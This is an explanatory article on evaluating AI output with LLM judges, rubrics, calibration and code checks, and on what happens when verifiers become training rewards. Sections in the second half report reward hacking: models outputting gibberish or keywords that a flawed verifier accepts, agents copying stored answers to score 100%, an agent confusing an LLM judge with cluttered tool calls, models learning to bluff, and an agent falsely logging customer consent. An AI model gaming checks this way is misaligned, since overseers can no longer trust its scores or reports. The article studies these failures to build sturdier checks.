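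The single rubric matched the experts best, with an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the team's baseline graders. If that error is a share of the full scale, 25 points is one mark on a scale from 1 to 5. Splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than simpler designs. The two methods for improving the prompt often added noise or fitted the judge too closely to artificial examples. The list of items sometimes helped with small models and with tasks that had many criteria, but it had no general advantage.

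In several cases, the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as people without expert training, and it cost less than a thousandth as much. RAND describes the comparison with people as a small, preliminary pilot, so it is weak evidence for replacing them with the judge.

The result may seem to conflict with OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which use narrow questions, because the two involve different kinds of judgment. Whether a reply contains a short apology has a fairly clear answer, while an expert's grade for a whole report may depend on how its strengths and weaknesses interact, which a judge that looks at each criterion separately can miss. Narrow questions seem more promising when the requirement is itself a list of separate conditions.

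### Written principles and unstated preferences

When principles conflict, a judge that reads a list of them decides between them itself, and the list doesn't show how. Clifford and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using three datasets in which people had chosen the better of two AI replies. A language model looked at some of the choices and proposed principles that might explain them, such as choosing the reply that "uses bullet points for clarity". The team then used up to 30 principles to predict people's choices on new pairs.

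The predictions came mainly from two methods. In one, an LLM judge read all the principles and both replies and picked a winner. In the other, a majority vote, a model applied each principle separately and a program counted the results. Suppose the principles on bullet points and concrete examples favour reply A, while the principle on professional language favours reply B. The vote goes to A by two to one, but the judge may choose B because it gives more weight to professional language, even though no principle sets that priority.

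The team also discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones. For example, one refined principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". The table gives averages over the three datasets and six models.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge matches people's choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |
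| Judge and vote agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the judge and the vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Each pair had only two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one was right. The accuracy figures imply that, out of every 100 pairs, the judge alone was right on about 15 and the vote alone on about 11. The judge's way of combining the principles therefore improved only slightly more than half of the results it changed.

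Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the judge's accuracy comes from its own background preferences rather than the principles. This is probably right, but the 3.8-point gap doesn't measure those preferences exactly. A judge can take into account how much better one reply satisfies a principle, while the vote counts narrow and clear wins equally. The team also chose the principles so that the majority vote would work well on the training pairs, where it scored 69.5% against the judge's 66.4%. Some of the vote's later disadvantage therefore comes from overfitting to those pairs. Running the judge without any principles would more directly estimate how much it relies on them.

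Refining the principles cut the gap to 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. A developer could then use the vote with little loss of accuracy and have a record of which principles decided each case, though that record would still depend on how a model interprets each principle.

Even a list of principles that accurately predicts people's choices may not explain why they made them. On one dataset, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced very different lists. DeepSeek's included understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's included practical advice about cash flow. Judges using the two lists matched people's choices 65.7% and 66.0% of the time. A company that publishes its judge's rubric therefore gives customers only a partial account of how the judge decides.

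### Calibrating a judge on human labels

A judge can report a probability along with its verdict, but the number may be far too confident. Sarkar corrected this with *Platt scaling*, which converts each raw score *s* into a probability:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit a set of labelled cases. If the verdicts a judge gives with 95% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the curve can lower that 95% to about 75%. Sarkar fitted the curve to 20 scenarios. On the remaining scenarios, the expected calibration error fell from 0.22–0.27 to 0.04–0.10.

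This is a large improvement for 20 labels, though the test had only 80 other scenarios, and the judge gave unreadable output for some of them. If *a* is positive, the correction keeps cases in the same order as their raw scores, so it can't fix a judge that ranks a stuffed advertisement above an honest one. The curve could also be wrong for stuffed advertisements if the developer fitted it only to ordinary ones.

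Adjusting the judge's prompt to fit human labels is riskier than adjusting two numbers, because a prompt can be changed in many more ways. Wahi tuned a prompt on 15 software projects until the judge matched the reference score on 80% of them. On all 54 projects, it matched 51.9%. Wahi attributes the drop to fitting the prompt too closely to the 15. But engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 projects, and a model had scored the other 39. If the prompt was tuned on the 15 that engineers scored, the drop could also come from the judge agreeing less with the model's scores than with the engineers'.

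### Faults in the system around the judge

The remaining entries in Wahi's catalogue show that a good judge can still produce a bad score. Wahi gives the total as eleven failures but lists twelve. In half of them, the fault lay mainly in the code, the labels or the test environment.

| Source of the fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Code that read the judge's reply | A new prompt had lost its rubric, so the judge's replies were unreadable. The code recorded a 3 for every score, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. |
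| Code that expected one data format | An agent gave correct answers as a list, and the scoring program crashed. |
| A test of word overlap | Correct quotations failed because they left out standard wording. |
| Code that loaded human labels | A missing phrase turned "breaks the rules" into "follows the rules" for some contracts. |
| A badly written test case | The agent could pass only by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. |
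| Stored results in the agent's workspace | Agents found the answers and scored 100% on a test where they scored 68.1% without access to them. |

The first fault was hard to notice because it improved the score. The system chose the broken prompt as its best version, and only a human review caught the fault. A developer could prevent this by counting an unreadable reply as an error instead of giving it a default score. Sarkar's judge produced unreadable replies for 7% to 16% of ordinary scenarios, so how a program handles them can noticeably affect a result.

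Wahi recommends letting coded checks overrule the judge, but says they can't fix three of its failures. These include treating a semicolon as worse than an unlawful three-year term and rejecting a correct explanation because of its wording. To reduce leniency, Wahi proposes having separate models argue for and against a high score, with fixed limits on the score when they confirm a serious fault. Wahi has not yet tested this design.

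## What happens when the check becomes a training reward

When a developer uses a checker as a training reward, and not only to score finished output, training moves the model towards outputs that the checker accepts, including kinds of output that nobody put in the test set. Wahi's system did a mild version of this when it rewrote an agent's instructions until a judge passed more of the agent's explanations. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward without getting better at the intended task.

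Most experiments on this use *verifiers*, which are checkers that compare an answer with a reference answer and return 1 or 0. In a common training method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and every answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times. Seven real attempts fail, and the eighth is a meaningless string that the verifier accepts by mistake. The average reward is 0.125, so the string has an advantage of about 2.6 and each real attempt about −0.4. The model then produces such strings a little more often, and each one the verifier accepts reinforces them again. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that this can happen without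 access to the verifier's code, because it requires only repeated feedback.

If only one in 10,000 test answers were a string like this, the mistake would hardly affect the verifier's measured accuracy, but after enough training it could affect most of the model's answers.

### Rules and models as rewards in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers for mathematics first on a fixed set of answers and then as training rewards. The set had 8,000 answers to questions from four collections. GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.93.

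Huang and colleagues ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on one strong model's answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was about 99% or higher throughout. Recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepted, was lower. The simplest verifier, which mostly matches strings, averaged 86% recall and fell to 78% on the hardest collection. The other two averaged 92–93% and fell to 86–88%. Huang and colleagues call right answers that a verifier rejects "false negatives", as the IFEval paper does. In one case, the rules rejected the angle "45°" because the reference answer was π/4.

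Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers can take more forms. A set of rules that works today may therefore reject more correct answers from the next model. On general science questions, the three programs accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier to recover some of these answers. The rules run first, and a small language model reviews only the answers they reject. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using different verifiers as the reward. The table shows the best score from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics tests, with a different training dataset for each column, and the third is a test of graduate-level science.

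| Reward | Mathematics, DeepScaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then a small general model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the team's fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The small general model raised the score from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about a quarter. That gain came from one run and could be partly luck. General-verifier, a published model trained to compare answers, improved scores on all three sets, which is more convincing.

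The verifier in the last row is the same small model after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Fine-tuning made it a better classifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Surprisingly, it did worse as a reward than the version without fine-tuning, and on science questions the model trained with it ended up slightly below its starting point. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to output a lone symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The table understates the damage because it gives each run's best score, not its last.

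### Why a verifier that only gives a verdict held up better

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of worthless answer, such as empty symbols and bare assertions that the answer is correct. Their fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% of these answers on average, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning. The two versions of xVerify accepted 0.1% and 0.4%. xVerify is a *discriminative* verifier, which outputs a verdict without writing out reasoning. The other verifiers were *generative*, which means they write out a comparison before deciding.

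The team suggests two reasons for the difference. First, a worthless answer can influence the reasoning that a generative verifier writes, and therefore its verdict. In one example, the verifier's written reasoning went from a stray bracket to a match with the reference answer. A discriminative verifier doesn't write out any reasoning, so it can't be misled in this way. Second, a discriminative verifier's training focuses on telling right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. These explanations are plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

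When the team used the larger xVerify model in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. The trained model scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a competition test, compared with 15.3% for a model trained with rules alone. This is in tension with Wahi's finding that a judge agreed better with reference scores when it gave its reasons first. Giving reasons may improve a judge's verdicts on ordinary output but also give a model in training more to exploit.

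The small general model in the hybrid verifier also accepted 12.3% of the worthless answers, yet the model being trained never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect the model being trained was too weak to find it. If so, a training run without reward hacking doesn't show that the verifier is safe with a stronger model. A larger verifier isn't necessarily safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers, but a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

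### Harder answers and Principia VerifyBench

Most answers in these collections are numbers or short expressions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) covers answers that are harder to compare, such as matrices, inequalities and piecewise functions. Math-verify, one of the rule-based programs that Huang and colleagues tested, failed to match "−4ni" with "−4in", which differ in letter order and in the formatting of one *i*.

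Aggarwal and colleagues built Principia VerifyBench to find out which verifiers to trust. They took 200 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same verdict. The annotators agreed with o3 in 94% of those cases and with math-verify in 6%. The benchmark leaves out every case in which the two verifiers agreed, so 94% is not math-verify's overall error rate.

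Math-verify both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that people rejected 88 of those 93. Its near-perfect precision on simple answers therefore doesn't carry over safely to complex ones, although the benchmark can't be used to measure how often it accepts wrong answers.

The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three verifiers as rewards. Before training, it averaged 13.31 on a mix of mathematics and science tests.

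| Verifier | Agreement with people on VerifyBench | Score after training on mostly numerical answers | Score after training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

When the answers were mostly numerical, the choice of verifier made little difference. When they were complex, GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model, was far better than the rest, though it may have had an advantage because it had also supplied the reference answers. Training with General-verifier left the model worse than it started, and worse than training with math-verify did, even though General-verifier agreed much more closely with people on the benchmark.

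Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training, but 83% agreement is more than a slight imperfection, and math-verify, which is also imperfect, did less harm. A likelier explanation is that the model learned to trigger general-verifier's false passes, though they don't report an analysis of the model's outputs that would confirm this. General-verifier had worked well for Huang and colleagues, who trained a different model on simpler answers and used the verifier only on answers the rules had rejected. A verifier's success in one training run is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

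### Which mistakes a model learns to use

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier to see which errors did harm. Rejecting correct answers at random mostly slowed learning. When the verifier instead accepted every output that contained a certain keyword, the effect on learning depended on the keyword.

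When the keyword was "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word and then do mostly correct arithmetic. It stopped improving early because once every answer in a group gets a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. When the keyword was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up the program's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

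The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. They depend more on how much extra reward the keyword brings and how often the model already uses it. A keyword that earned the reward only half the time did not become common in the model's answers. False alarms can also change behaviour. When the verifier rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

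A verifier's mistakes also do more harm when the same trick works on many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the verifier accepted some wrong strings along with the right answer. Reward hacking increased as more questions shared the same wrong string, even though the overall rate of false passes was held constant. Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure how many questions share the same mistake.

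A checker's accuracy on a fixed test set partly predicts how well it will work as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a model worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. Between those levels, and for small differences, accuracy is a poor predictor. In another study, xVerify was far more accurate than math-verify as a classifier but added only 0.8 points as a reward. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used a model above 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical.

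### Judges with rubrics as rewards

When a task has no reference answer, developers often have an LLM judge score the model's replies against a list of criteria and use the score as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models whether the reply met the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit.

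When GPT-4o-mini judged replies to medical questions, all three reference models rejected 39% of its new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion with two parts when the reply met only one. The reference models can also be wrong, but they agreed with human graders about as often as human graders agree with each other.

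Problems remained even with a better judge. Strong models preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they compared whole replies without it. The trained model's replies covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise. Many of the criteria tested whether something was present, which a model can easily satisfy by adding a sentence.

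Similar problems occur when the judge reads an agent's actions. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used a mix of coded and model-based checks as a reward. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with complicated code that confused the LLM judge into passing them. Adding a style check stopped this.

### A reward for honest confidence

A reward for right answers alone encourages overconfidence even if the verifier never makes a mistake. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making, and the model loses nothing by sounding sure of it. Rewarding claims can be worse than rewarding answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a reward that a model gets for declaring a statement derivable or a program correct, without proof and whether or not the declaration is true. Models trained this way can learn to bluff, though those better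 at producing checkable proofs bluffed less.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward for being right:

reward = o − (q − o)²

where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | −0.81 |
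| 0.3 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | −0.09 |

Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27. If it states 0.3, its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. Stating the true chance gives a higher expected reward, whatever that chance is.

A model might try to earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. The first term prevents this from paying. A model that honestly states its chance *p* can expect

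p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

which is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer and grows with *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating how likely that is. Some other proper scores lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and about 0.65. A model would then do better with a deliberately wrong answer than with an honest one that has a 50% chance.

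Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They also did the same kind of training on mathematics. The table compares their reward with one based only on whether the answer is right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and "other tasks" are kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

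| Training and test | Accuracy, right answers only | Accuracy, with Brier penalty | Calibration error, right answers only | Calibration error, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on other tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

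Calibration improved greatly with little change in accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model with ordinary training was right 63% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 37 points, as one would expect if it claimed to be nearly certain every time. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced the gap to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt.

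On unfamiliar tasks, the average gap was still 21 to 25 points. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer was right did as well on calibration and was better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. However, it required running a second model.

This reward depends on the checker that decides which answers count as right. For HotpotQA, the check was an exact string match. If such a check rejected 14% of right answers, a model that was always right would get the highest reward by stating 86% confidence. It would learn to predict whether the checker will accept an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. The method also needs an answer key, so it can't directly train a model to be honest about questions that lack one, such as why sales fell.

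### A reward for hedge words

A developer without an answer key might instead reward hedges, for instance by adding 0.2 to the reward for any reply that contains "may", "probably" or a similar word. The bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, so the model earns the most reward by hedging every answer. "The capital of Australia is probably Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra" would both get the bonus. Once every answer contains "probably", readers can no longer use the word to judge which answers to doubt. A penalty for boosters such as "certainly" would fail in a similar way, because the model could drop them and still state its guesses as fact.

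This is an inference from how the reward works, since none of these experiments rewarded hedges. In the closest one, the model learned to start its answers with the rewarded word, "Certainly". A stock hedge also fits almost any question, and *Wrong the Same Way* found the most reward hacking under that condition. The damage might be milder than in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, where the keyword earned the full reward even for a wrong answer. If hedges earned only a small bonus on top of a reward for accuracy, the model would still gain by getting more answers right, and only its hedges would become meaningless.

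DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward for putting its reasoning between tags was equally easy to satisfy, but the developers wanted only the tags from that check. A hedge, by contrast, is useful only if the model leaves it out when it is sure.

A developer could reward well-calibrated hedging by converting each hedge into a probability and applying Damani and colleagues' formula. If "possibly" counted as 0.3, a right answer with "possibly" would earn 0.51, while one with wording that counted as 0.9 would earn 0.99, so needless hedging would lower the model's reward. This method would need an answer key, and the model would learn the developer's conversion table, which may differ from how readers understand the words.

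## Using code and models together

A developer who has both a code check and an LLM judge for the same requirement must decide what to do when the two disagree. Suppose a product generates 10,000 replies, and 200 of them break a rule. The code check catches 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 acceptable replies. The judge catches 85% and wrongly flags 5%. The developer could withhold a reply when either checker flags it, or only when both do.

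If the checkers' errors are independent, both miss a violation 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% of the time, so withholding a reply when either checker flags it catches 188 of the 200 violations. Withholding a reply only when both flag it catches 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%, or 102. The last two columns of the table assume that a false alarm costs $2 for the time a person spends reading the reply.

| Withhold the reply if | False passes | False alarms | Precision | Total cost, $50 per false pass | Total cost, $5 per false pass |
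|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code flags it | 80 | 98 | 55% | $4,196 | $596 |
| The judge flags it | 30 | 490 | 26% | $2,480 | $1,130 |
| Either flags it | 12 | 583 | 24% | $1,766 | $1,226 |
| Both flag it | 98 | 5 | 95% | $4,910 | $500 |

Withholding an output when either the code or the judge flags it is best if a false pass is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring both flags is best if a false pass is less than about five times as bad, and between those ratios it is best to use the code alone. With these error rates, using the judge alone is never best.

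The rules also differ in how many calls to the judge they require. If the code runs first, the judge reads only the 218 replies the code flagged when both flags are required, but reads the other 9,782 when either flag is enough. At one cent per call, the first rule costs about $2 and the second about $98.

Independence here means that the judge is as likely to catch a violation that the code missed as one that the code caught, and that the judge's false alarms are unrelated to the code's. This often won't hold. If the code misses every violation that the judge misses, withholding a reply when either one flags it catches only 170 violations, the same as the judge alone. If the judge wrongly flags everything that the code wrongly flags, such as replies that quote a banned phrase to reject it, requiring both flags leaves 98 false alarms, and precision is 51% instead of 95%. Code and a language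 model work differently, so they may share fewer mistakes than two language models do, but neither can find a violation that left no trace in the record.

### Splitting the requirement

Often the developer can have code and a model check different parts of a rule instead of having both answer the same question. In the rule about conflicts of interest, code can check the three-day deadline and a model can assess whether the conflict is material.

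*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers divide requirements between code and model judges. A language model suggests criteria for a prompt, and the developer edits them and chooses which kind of check to use for each one. The model then writes several versions of each check, and EvalGen keeps the version that best matches the developer's grades.

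The team tried this on 100 product descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written from Amazon listings and reviews. Code checked the word limit, the Markdown formatting and that there were no links, while a judge checked that the description contained nothing negative about the product. SPADE, an earlier automated tool, generated a Python function to detect negative comments by looking for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed".

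EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while each tool wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. The judge may explain some of EvalGen's advantage, but a person had also chosen its criteria. In a second test, on summaries of medical conversations, each tool caught a third of the bad outputs.

The 39% suggests a drawback of splitting. If an output has to pass every check, false alarms accumulate, just as they do when either of two flags is enough to fail it. Ten independent checks that each wrongly fail 3% of good outputs will together fail 26% of them. A developer therefore has to measure the whole set as well as each check.

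Splitting can also show where an existing tool uses a judge unnecessarily. AgentPex, which Sharma and colleagues built to find rules in an agent's prompt, stores forbidden sequences of actions as pairs of tool names. It also extracts the types and limits of the values that each tool accepts. A model has to read the prompt to find these rules, but a program could then check the log of every run against them. AgentPex instead uses LLM judges to evaluate the log.

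### Letting code overrule a model

When code and a model check different aspects of the same output, Wahi lets either one reject it, even if the other passes it.

The system that uses this rule is called PROCTOR, and it improves an agent's instructions over many rounds. One model diagnoses the agent's failures and another drafts a change. A program then checks four things:

- whether the change adds too many examples;
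- whether it makes too many edits;
- whether the new text tells the agent to read files or run commands;
- whether the instructions still produce output in the required format.

If the change passes, a third model judges whether it applies generally or only fits the test cases. The system then applies the change, reruns the training tests and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

This is the rule of acting on either flag. It fits here because a bad change can mislead every later round, while a wrong rejection usually only leads to another attempt, with up to three allowed. The coded checks run first, so the system doesn't use a model to review a change that would fail anyway.

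Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. Six followed a fall in the pass rate, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three of the changes told the agent to use tools, and two added too many examples. These figures are only weak evidence for the veto, because Wahi doesn't report how many good changes the checks rejected. In some suites, an LLM judge also decides which tests pass, so code that compares two pass rates still depends on the judge. The 13 also include the prompt that had lost its rubric, although Wahi says the system promoted that prompt and a person caught it.

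Wahi also uses code to check for results that look too good. The badly written test that no honest agent could pass exposed agents that were copying stored answers. Wahi recommends putting a test like this, called a *canary*, in every suite. A program can then flag any agent that passes it, even if nobody knows how the agent cheated.

Code should make the final decision to reject an output only if its rejections are rarely wrong. A comparison of $140 with a $100 limit meets that condition. The regex for refusals in the shop example doesn't, because a third of its flags were false alarms, and a veto would make all of them final. The hybrid mathematics verifier instead let a model overturn the rules' rejections, since the rules were much more reliable when they accepted an answer than when they rejected one. Before choosing which checker can overrule the other, a developer should therefore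 measure separately how often the code is right when it passes an output and when it rejects one.

### Having a model write the programs

A developer can also have a model write a checking program once and then run the program without the model. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with PAJAMA, a system that picks the better of two replies. GPT-4o wrote 52 Python programs that score a reply on qualities such as relevance, readability and structure. The programs for structure count words such as "therefore" and "however", so they would give the circular argument about the bridge some credit for its "Therefore". Other programs use small trained classifiers to assess factual accuracy or safety, which makes them partly learned checkers.

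PAJAMA runs each program on both replies and counts a vote for the reply that scores higher. It estimates each program's accuracy from how the programs agree and disagree, and gives more weight to those that seem more accurate. On one dataset, this weighting beat a simple majority vote by about five percentage points. But programs that share a mistake also agree with one another, so they may look more accurate than they are.

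Writing the programs cost about five cents. The team estimated that having GPT-4o label the three training sets, which contained about 56,000 to 233,000 pairs each, would cost between $133 and $300 per set. The programs' labels were less accurate, though. A small model trained on them chose the right reply 72.8% of the time on one test and 63.3% on another, compared with 82.9% and 74.5% for the same model trained on labels from GPT models.

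The team emphasises that the programs' labels gave better results on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a test for reward models. This was true for two of the three training sets. One gain was from 38.4% to 40.6%, but guessing would have scored about 50%. The other, from 48.7% to 57.4%, is more convincing.

The later version of PAJAMA in *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) gives a better idea of what the approach can do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each dataset, guided by ten rubrics. The programs could use only standard text and arithmetic functions, and could not call language models. Each program abstains when its scores for the two replies are too close. PAJAMA keeps only the 8 to 21 programs that do best on a small labelled set.

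One rubric requires a program to reward hedges such as "likely" and penalise overconfident claims, and another requires visible reasoning. A program limited to text and arithmetic runs into the same problems with these properties as a hand-written word list. The study reports how well whole committees of programs chose the better reply, so it doesn't show that any single program can detect overconfidence or missing reasoning.

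The committees of programs chose the right reply 78.1% of the time over five datasets, about as often as a language model with 13 billion parameters, and ran 47 times faster. GPT-4.1 scored 87.7%. The committees' two best results, 88.8% and 81.1%, were on datasets that GPT-4 had labelled. On the two test sets with human labels, the committees scored 72.2% and 70.4%. GPT-4.1 also did worse on these sets, scoring 75.6% and 79.9%, so the committees nearly matched it on the first.

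PAJAMA can also send uncertain pairs to a judge. The table shows how accuracy changed as the system sent more pairs to three different judges.

| Judge | 3% sent | 32% sent | 52% sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.0% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 87.7% |

The combination was more accurate than the weakest judge in the table because the programs outperformed that judge on their high-confidence pairs. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, using the programs for those pairs lowered accuracy on average. A developer with a strong judge would therefore use the programs to save time and money, but would lose some accuracy.

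A person can also read and correct a program, but not a judge's internal reasoning. When the team made changes that shouldn't matter, the programs changed their verdicts less often than the judges did, but most of this advantage came from one test, which swapped the order of the replies. Swapping has no effect on the programs because they score each reply separately, while the judges in the comparison changed their verdicts at least 40% of the time. Across the other four changes, such as added formatting or fake citations, the programs changed their verdicts 15% of the time on average, compared with 6% for Gemma-3-12B.

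The team then had a coding agent remove features such as bonuses for bullet points. This reduced the share of verdicts changed by formatting from 23.1% to 13.7%. But the formatted reply won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%, even though the two replies were equally good. The bias was easy to find by reading the code, but removing it still took testing.

### Making the system report in fixed fields

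PAJAMA's programs have to interpret whatever a model writes. A developer who controls the system under test can make the code's job easier by requiring it to report in fixed fields. VERA did this with security analyses, and the same approach works for the shop that allows refunds within 30 days on unused items. Suppose its assistant has to complete these fields before it can approve a refund:

| Field | What code can check |
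|---|---|
| `delivery_date` | It matches the courier's record |
| `request_date` | It matches the customer's message and is within 30 days of delivery |
| `amount` | It is no more than the customer paid |
| `photo_id` | It names a photo that the customer sent |
| `item_unused` | It says "yes", but not whether the photo supports this |

Only the last field needs a judge, which can receive the photo and answer one narrow question about the seal. An empty field also shows that a step was skipped, which is hard to notice in prose.

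The same method helps with scope. A coding agent could list the files it intends to change before it starts, and a program could compare the list with the files the agent changed. An agent could defeat the check by listing every file, so the user or a judge would have to approve the list first. For overconfidence, the model can state its confidence as a numerical probability in a field, which a program can score once the right answers are known.

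Fixed fields don't control the text around them, so an assistant can enter 60% in a confidence field and still write "certainly" beside it. For routine messages, the developer can avoid this by having code build the sentence from the fields. If the assistant also writes free text, a checker has to read that too.

A reporting format can itself cause failures. For example, Wahi's scoring program crashed when an agent returned its answers as a list. PROCTOR now tests whether the output format has changed before it accepts new instructions.

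The biggest weakness is that the system under test fills in the fields itself, so a false entry can pass every test of format and consistency. In the refund example, the first four checks are useful because they compare the assistant's entries with the courier's record, the order and the customer's messages.

### COVER

COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify", uses code only where this independence from the agent holds. Rhodes designed it after finding that models can't reliably tell which predicates code can settle and which need a judge. It works in three stages.

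1. **Nomination.** Several models label each predicate, and COVER first considers the ones that all of them call decidable. In Rhodes's pseudocode, it can try other predicates afterwards if the budget allows.
2. **Synthesis.** A model writes a check with two parts: a set of named facts to look up in the record of the agent's actions, and a rule that combines them. When the check runs, a model fills in the facts and code applies the rule.
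3. **Testing.** The check has to pass four gates before it replaces the judge for that predicate.

The *structure* gate rejects a check that takes the answer itself as an input, such as one whose only fact is "the disclosure was adequate". The *groundedness* gate tests whether the facts come from fields that the surrounding system writes and the agent can't change. The *sensitivity* gate changes the facts and rejects a check whose verdict never changes, such as one that passes everything. The *invariance* gate adds neutral wording around the record and tests whether the verdict stays the same. If a check fails a gate, lacks a field or crashes, a judge evaluates the predicate instead.

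The customer consent rule shows why groundedness matters. The credit agent writes `customer_consent_logged`, so a check that reads only this field would pass cases where the agent recorded consent that the customer never gave. The check could also pass the sensitivity and invariance gates, because its verdict changes with the field and ignores the wording of the conversation, so finding the problem requires checking who writes the field.

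A developer could make the rule checkable by having customers sign electronically through a separate service that records the time. Suppose the service records Ana's signature at 14:02 and the system's log shows that the agent set the field at 14:05. Code can confirm from these two records, neither written by the agent, that Ana signed first. If the agent set the field for Ben, who never signed, the same check reports a violation. If consent remains a spoken "yes, go ahead" in a phone call, a judge still has to interpret the transcript.

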